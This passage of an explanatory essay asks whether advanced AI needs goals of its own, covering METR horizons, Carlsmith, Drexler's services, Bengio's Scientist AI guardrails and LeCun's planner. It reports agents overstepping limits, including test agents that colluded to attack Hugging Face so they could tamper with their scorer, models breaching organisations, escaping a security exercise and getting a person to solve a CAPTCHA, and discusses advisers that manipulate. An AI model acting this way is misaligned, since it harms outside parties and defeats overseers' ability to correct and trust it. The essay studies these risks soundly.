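| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the January figures for those models may be somewhat high. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

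Even with these cautions, the horizon grew more than 200-fold in three years. This fits Soares's claim, since an agent that finishes a day's work has to recover from many mistakes. But METR scores only whether the agent succeeds and doesn't measure wanting separately, so its results can't show that success and wanting increased together. A task can also be long without being very unpredictable. Stronger evidence would come from agents that meet an obstacle nobody expected them to overcome, especially one their developers put there on purpose.

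### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, agents taking a computer security test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

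According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents had quickly found a way to cheat on the test, but their reasoning showed that they mistakenly worried the automatic scorer would reject results obtained that way. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

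Other such reports appeared in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that the model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

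The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence of persistence. The agents kept working towards a result for days, found new routes when the obvious ones failed, and treated limits on their behaviour as further obstacles, as Soares had warned such systems would. In his behaviourist sense, they wanted something, and they pursued it past a much wider range of obstacles than a chess program does.

But the apparent target came largely from the test. An agent that will do almost anything to pass an assigned test might work just as hard on a different task the next day. That could be very dangerous, but it is compatible with Christiano's reply to Soares that people may be able to change what a system wants by changing its prompt.

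The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though. Training that rewards high scores could plausibly lead a model to deceive the scorer instead of solving the exercise. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, so rewards may have strengthened the habit. The two rates in the British simulation also suggest that the tendency to go beyond a task depends on the model as well as its instructions. If a model pursues high scores in every task, regardless of its prompt, one could reasonably call that a lasting goal of its own.

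Some agents don't fit this description, because they deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. They may have adopted a shared goal from the message board, in which case that goal was also in text the model read. Or training may have made them inclined to cooperate. The investigation relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out what caused a decision, so it can't rule out either explanation.

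According to The Decoder, METR has said that to find the causes of such behaviour, investigators would need to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changed. Running the same models on tasks without a scorer would be particularly informative, because an agent whose only goal is to pass its test would then have no reason to attack anyone.

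## Could advanced AI be built without goals of its own?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have had no goal beyond the one in their test. Whether far more capable systems could also have no goals beyond their assigned tasks matters for *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If advanced intelligence requires lasting goals of its own, safety depends on developers giving every such system the right ones. Otherwise, developers might be able to build very capable systems without solving that problem first.

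In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI meant to supply two towns with electricity, but whose faulty objective makes it cut one off in certain storms. This failure is harmful, but people can correct it. The AI would be far more dangerous if it also took over other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to remove it. Carlsmith argues that a system that plans well and understands its situation will by default have reasons to do such things, because gaining and keeping power helps with almost any objective.

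In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that these reasons apply mainly to open-ended goals about the indefinite future. A system that has one minute to translate a page gains nothing from still being switched on next year. A goal for a single task can still lead to harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but it gives the system no reason to stop people from setting a different goal afterwards.

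### Dividing the work among services

Drexler proposed that people could get everything they want from advanced AI through a collection of services. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Suppose a company wants a malaria drug. One service could read the research, another could propose molecules, a third could predict which are toxic, and a fourth could design the trials. People would choose the disease and approve each trial. If a job needed a service that didn't exist, a service for developing AI would build it.

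Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system benefits from knowing a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but if developers train it for quality and efficiency, he expects it to apply that knowledge only to the text it is translating. It also doesn't need to redesign itself, because a separate service does the development. Testers can therefore examine a finished product that stays the same.

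*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected *foundation models*, large models that developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. The critic got the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each job, though Drexler may not have meant this. In practice, one language model can both read the malaria research and design the trial. This doesn't refute Drexler's claim that a system with broad knowledge can do a narrow task, but services that share a model may also share its faults.

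A collection of services can also plan even if no single service does. Carlsmith imagines automating the strategy of a company's chief executive. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the systems try to raise earnings, though none of them does so alone. Dividing the work therefore doesn't remove the planning, but it lets people inspect the steps and take over some of them, as in agents whose scaffold keeps the plan in a file.

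### A model that plays characters

The pseudonymous researcher Janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that a language model trained only to predict text is neither an agent nor a tool. Janus compared it to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a thief and a detective. Likewise, the model can write a thief who plans a robbery and then a detective who plans an arrest, without having either goal itself.

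Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, agree that learning to predict human text doesn't make a model goal-directed. But they warn that a prompt can evoke a character with goals nobody mentioned, such as avoiding being switched off, and developers can't check every prompt in advance. They add that developers usually then train the model on instructions and human feedback, which gives it preferences. Janus's description therefore fits a model before this further training better than it fits the assistants people use.

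A character played by a model can do as much damage with a harmful goal as a model that has the goal itself, for as long as the character lasts. But a new prompt can replace the character, so its wanting is the controllable kind that Christiano describes.

### The Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid imitating people in the first place. The 2025 paper by him and his colleagues proposes a *Scientist AI*, which has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to give the probability that an answer is true. Theories get more weight if they are short and fit the data:

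weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Suppose two theories explain the laboratory results for a malaria drug equally well. According to the first, the drug is harmless. The second is three bits longer, so it gets one-eighth of the weight, and it implies a 50 per cent chance of liver damage. The weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and the inference machine averages the two predictions:

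chance of damage = 8/9 × 0 + 1/9 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

A system that relied only on the best theory would classify the drug as safe. The Scientist AI could instead act as a *guardrail*, software that blocks an action when the estimated chance of harm is too high.

Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. They aim to build a system that has no goals and almost no way to affect the world, because it can only report probabilities. The system also has to distinguish what is true from what people say. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The training data should record only that the company said so, and the system must infer from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

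Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the proposal further at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. Their Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Anything that requires choosing actions goes into separate software that people can inspect. Before this software releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely harm is with and without the release, and withholds the answer if:

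ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld) > α

If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the left side is about 0.70, so a limit α of 0.5 would block the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in many answers that fit together. If a plan required 20 such errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But the errors wouldn't be independent if one hidden goal caused them all. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in the training would favour such a goal, but their proof requires assuming that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with.

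The 2026 paper specifies what the data-preparation software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Its guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Misuse could be easy, because anyone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. By September 2026, *AI Safety* was describing the Predictor as a supervisor for agents. It might, for example, assess a software patch that an agent is about to install. The whole system then has a goal, and the Predictor is meant to make pursuing it safer.

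### Answers that make themselves true

The Scientist AI is a kind of oracle, but even an oracle can affect the world through its answers. Suppose one publishes the chance that shops will run out of rice this week. A forecast of 5 per cent would be accurate because people would shop as usual, but so would a forecast of 98 per cent, because it would cause panic buying.

A common scoring rule gives forecasters a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability they assigned to what happened. The average penalty is about 0.20 for the calm answer and 0.10 for the answer that causes a panic, because the panic makes the outcome more certain. An oracle that learns from the results of its published answers could therefore learn to cause panics, even though nobody gave it a goal.

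Learning only from fixed data removes this incentive, but the oracle still has to give some answer. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that it could predict what would happen in a world where it had no influence. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence what they do. It proposes reporting a set of values, so that the oracle doesn't pick between self-fulfilling answers. This is more honest, but it may be less useful to a shopkeeper deciding how much rice to order.

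### A planner with a fixed objective

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to put goals and planning at the centre of the machine. LeCun (2022) described the design in a position paper when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. It has six modules:

- *Perception* estimates the present state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts the states that imagined actions would lead to.
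- The *cost* module gives each state a number that measures the machine's "discomfort".
- The *actor* looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- *Short-term memory* stores states and their costs.
- The *configurator* prepares the other modules for the task.

If *s* is a state and *a* an action, the actor chooses its actions to minimise:

*C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*ₙ), where each *s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

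Suppose the cost for the parcel robot is the number of doors between the parcel and its address, added up over each room the robot enters. From the hall, the direct route to the office passes through the workshop and has a total cost of 1 + 0 = 1. A detour through the library has a total cost of 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6, so the actor chooses the direct route. The design also has a reactive mode for familiar situations, which chooses an action without a search.

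The design contains both lasting goals and goals for one task. According to 2024 slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, the cost module includes an intrinsic cost that can't change. The configurator sets up the machine for each task. In an example from VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines*, a machine that needs to drive in a nail sets its perception to look for heavy, solid objects and its cost module to measure whether they are within reach.

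LeCun (2023) calls this approach "objective-driven AI". He argues that it would be more capable than a language model and also safer, because the machine could act only to meet its objectives, and engineers could include guardrails among them. The discussion *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* objects that safety would then depend on specifying the objectives correctly. If one objective were to minimize human pain, a sufficiently capable machine might keep everyone sedated. People could read that objective in advance and still not foresee this result.

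The guardrails would also depend on modules that can make mistakes. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a trained neural network. If the perception module fails to recognise a person behind a curtain, a rule against hurting people won't raise the cost of driving through the curtain. LeCun expects engineers to improve such guardrails gradually, as they have with other machines. That is reasonable as long as the machine can't stop engineers from correcting it.

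Engineers have built parts of this design. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, robot arms could use it to pick up and move objects, planning from a picture of the desired result. The picture is a goal for one task, and the system has no intrinsic cost. It is still far from the full design, which has to configure itself for any task and plan at several levels of detail.

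### Would tools lose to agents?

Someone who doubts that advanced AI will lack goals may think that nobody can build it without them, or that people can but will choose to build agents instead. Most of the arguments support only the second view.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will win because people want results, not advice. A driver doesn't want good directions so much as to arrive. People are also slow. If a person's checks take up a fraction *h* of the time needed for each decision, making the machine faster can speed up the whole process by at most:

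1 / *h*

If human checks take up half the time a task requires, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed. In chess tournaments where people and programs played as teams, the people eventually contributed little beyond preparing openings, and sometimes lost games by clicking the wrong move.

Drexler accepts that competition may force people to hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI. He thinks the pressure is much weaker for strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. The popularity of language-model agents supports Branwen's prediction that people would want machines that act. But a customer who wants a website repaired has no reason to pay for a machine that keeps pursuing that or any other goal once the site works.

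An open-ended task, such as making as much money as possible, never finishes, so the goal an owner gives an agent may last as long as any goal of the agent's own. The important question is then whether the owner can still change that goal.

Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their data. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest toxic dose among 1,000. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs about 10 tests. If it picked doses at random, it would typically need hundreds. Branwen cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict people's moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

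These are good reasons to let a system choose what to learn from, but choosing doesn't require a lasting goal. The laboratory's halving rule doesn't require planning either. Bengio and colleagues argue that people could use a Scientist AI's probabilities to choose informative experiments without training an agent. A predictor that learns only from fixed data would still depend on someone else to run those experiments, so it might learn more slowly than an agent that runs its own.

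Branwen also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose just to answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Branwen acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that agents can be harder to build and need more computation to train. Even if the proof is right, it shows only that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, so a tool could still be extremely capable.

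### Could planning appear anyway?

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect advanced AI to plan in pursuit of objectives. He counts a system as doing this even if it plans only when someone gives it a task, so none of the three is an argument that advanced AI must have a lasting goal.

Carlsmith finds usefulness the most convincing reason to expect advanced AI to plan toward goals. Running experiments or selling products seems to require predicting the results of actions and choosing accordingly. But he warns that people have often been wrong to infer that a machine needs some ability because humans use it for the same task. Chess networks that reached a high level without search are one example. He says it would be a substantial comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

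His second reason is that planners may be the cheapest systems to build. If the only affordable wood were flammable, he argues, manufacturers would make flammable tables even though no customer wants a fire. Similarly, the easiest way to get a system that learns new jobs quickly may be to train a general planner and adapt it. Bengio's group is trying to develop a safer alternative, but it has to be affordable too.

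Carlsmith's third reason is that planning may arise as a by-product, even in a system trained only to predict. This is the most serious objection, because it suggests that an attempt to build a system without goals could fail without anyone noticing. The Sokoban network learned to plan although nobody built in a planner. Answering a hard question may also require a system to decide which lines of reasoning to follow or abandon, and that is a kind of planning.

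A program can search for an answer without searching for ways to change the world. A program that looks for a proof, for example, compares possible steps in the proof, not ways to influence whoever checks it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that an oracle, an AI built to answer questions, might make the world simpler so that it would be easier to predict, but a predictor that learns only from fixed records would gain nothing in training by doing this.

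Advice is riskier because its results depend on whether people follow it. Suppose one plan would save a company £10 million, but its managers have only a 30 per cent chance of accepting it. Another would save £6 million and has a 90 per cent chance. An adviser rewarded in training for actual savings will prefer the second plan, which is worth £5.4 million on average compared with £3 million. It will also earn more reward if it learns to manipulate the managers. Drexler suggests judging each plan by what it would achieve *if* the managers followed it, which favours the first plan and removes the reward for persuasion. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers that tell clients what they like to hear.

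Even an honest AI adviser might recommend that people give it more power. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal will use all the available resources, including the AI itself. This recommendation can follow from the question people ask, even if the AI doesn't want power. People could refuse, or ask only for plans that they can carry out themselves, but the plan would then be less effective.

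Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't get obedient tools just by wanting them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on their book's website, predicts that AIs will become more driven as developers train them on harder problems. Its examples include o1's escape from a broken security exercise and another OpenAI model that devised a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Both models had a task to complete, so these cases are weak evidence about a system that learns only to predict from fixed data. A fair test would require a predictor of comparable ability. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the methods they hoped to use had been tried only on specialised theories, which were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to generate.
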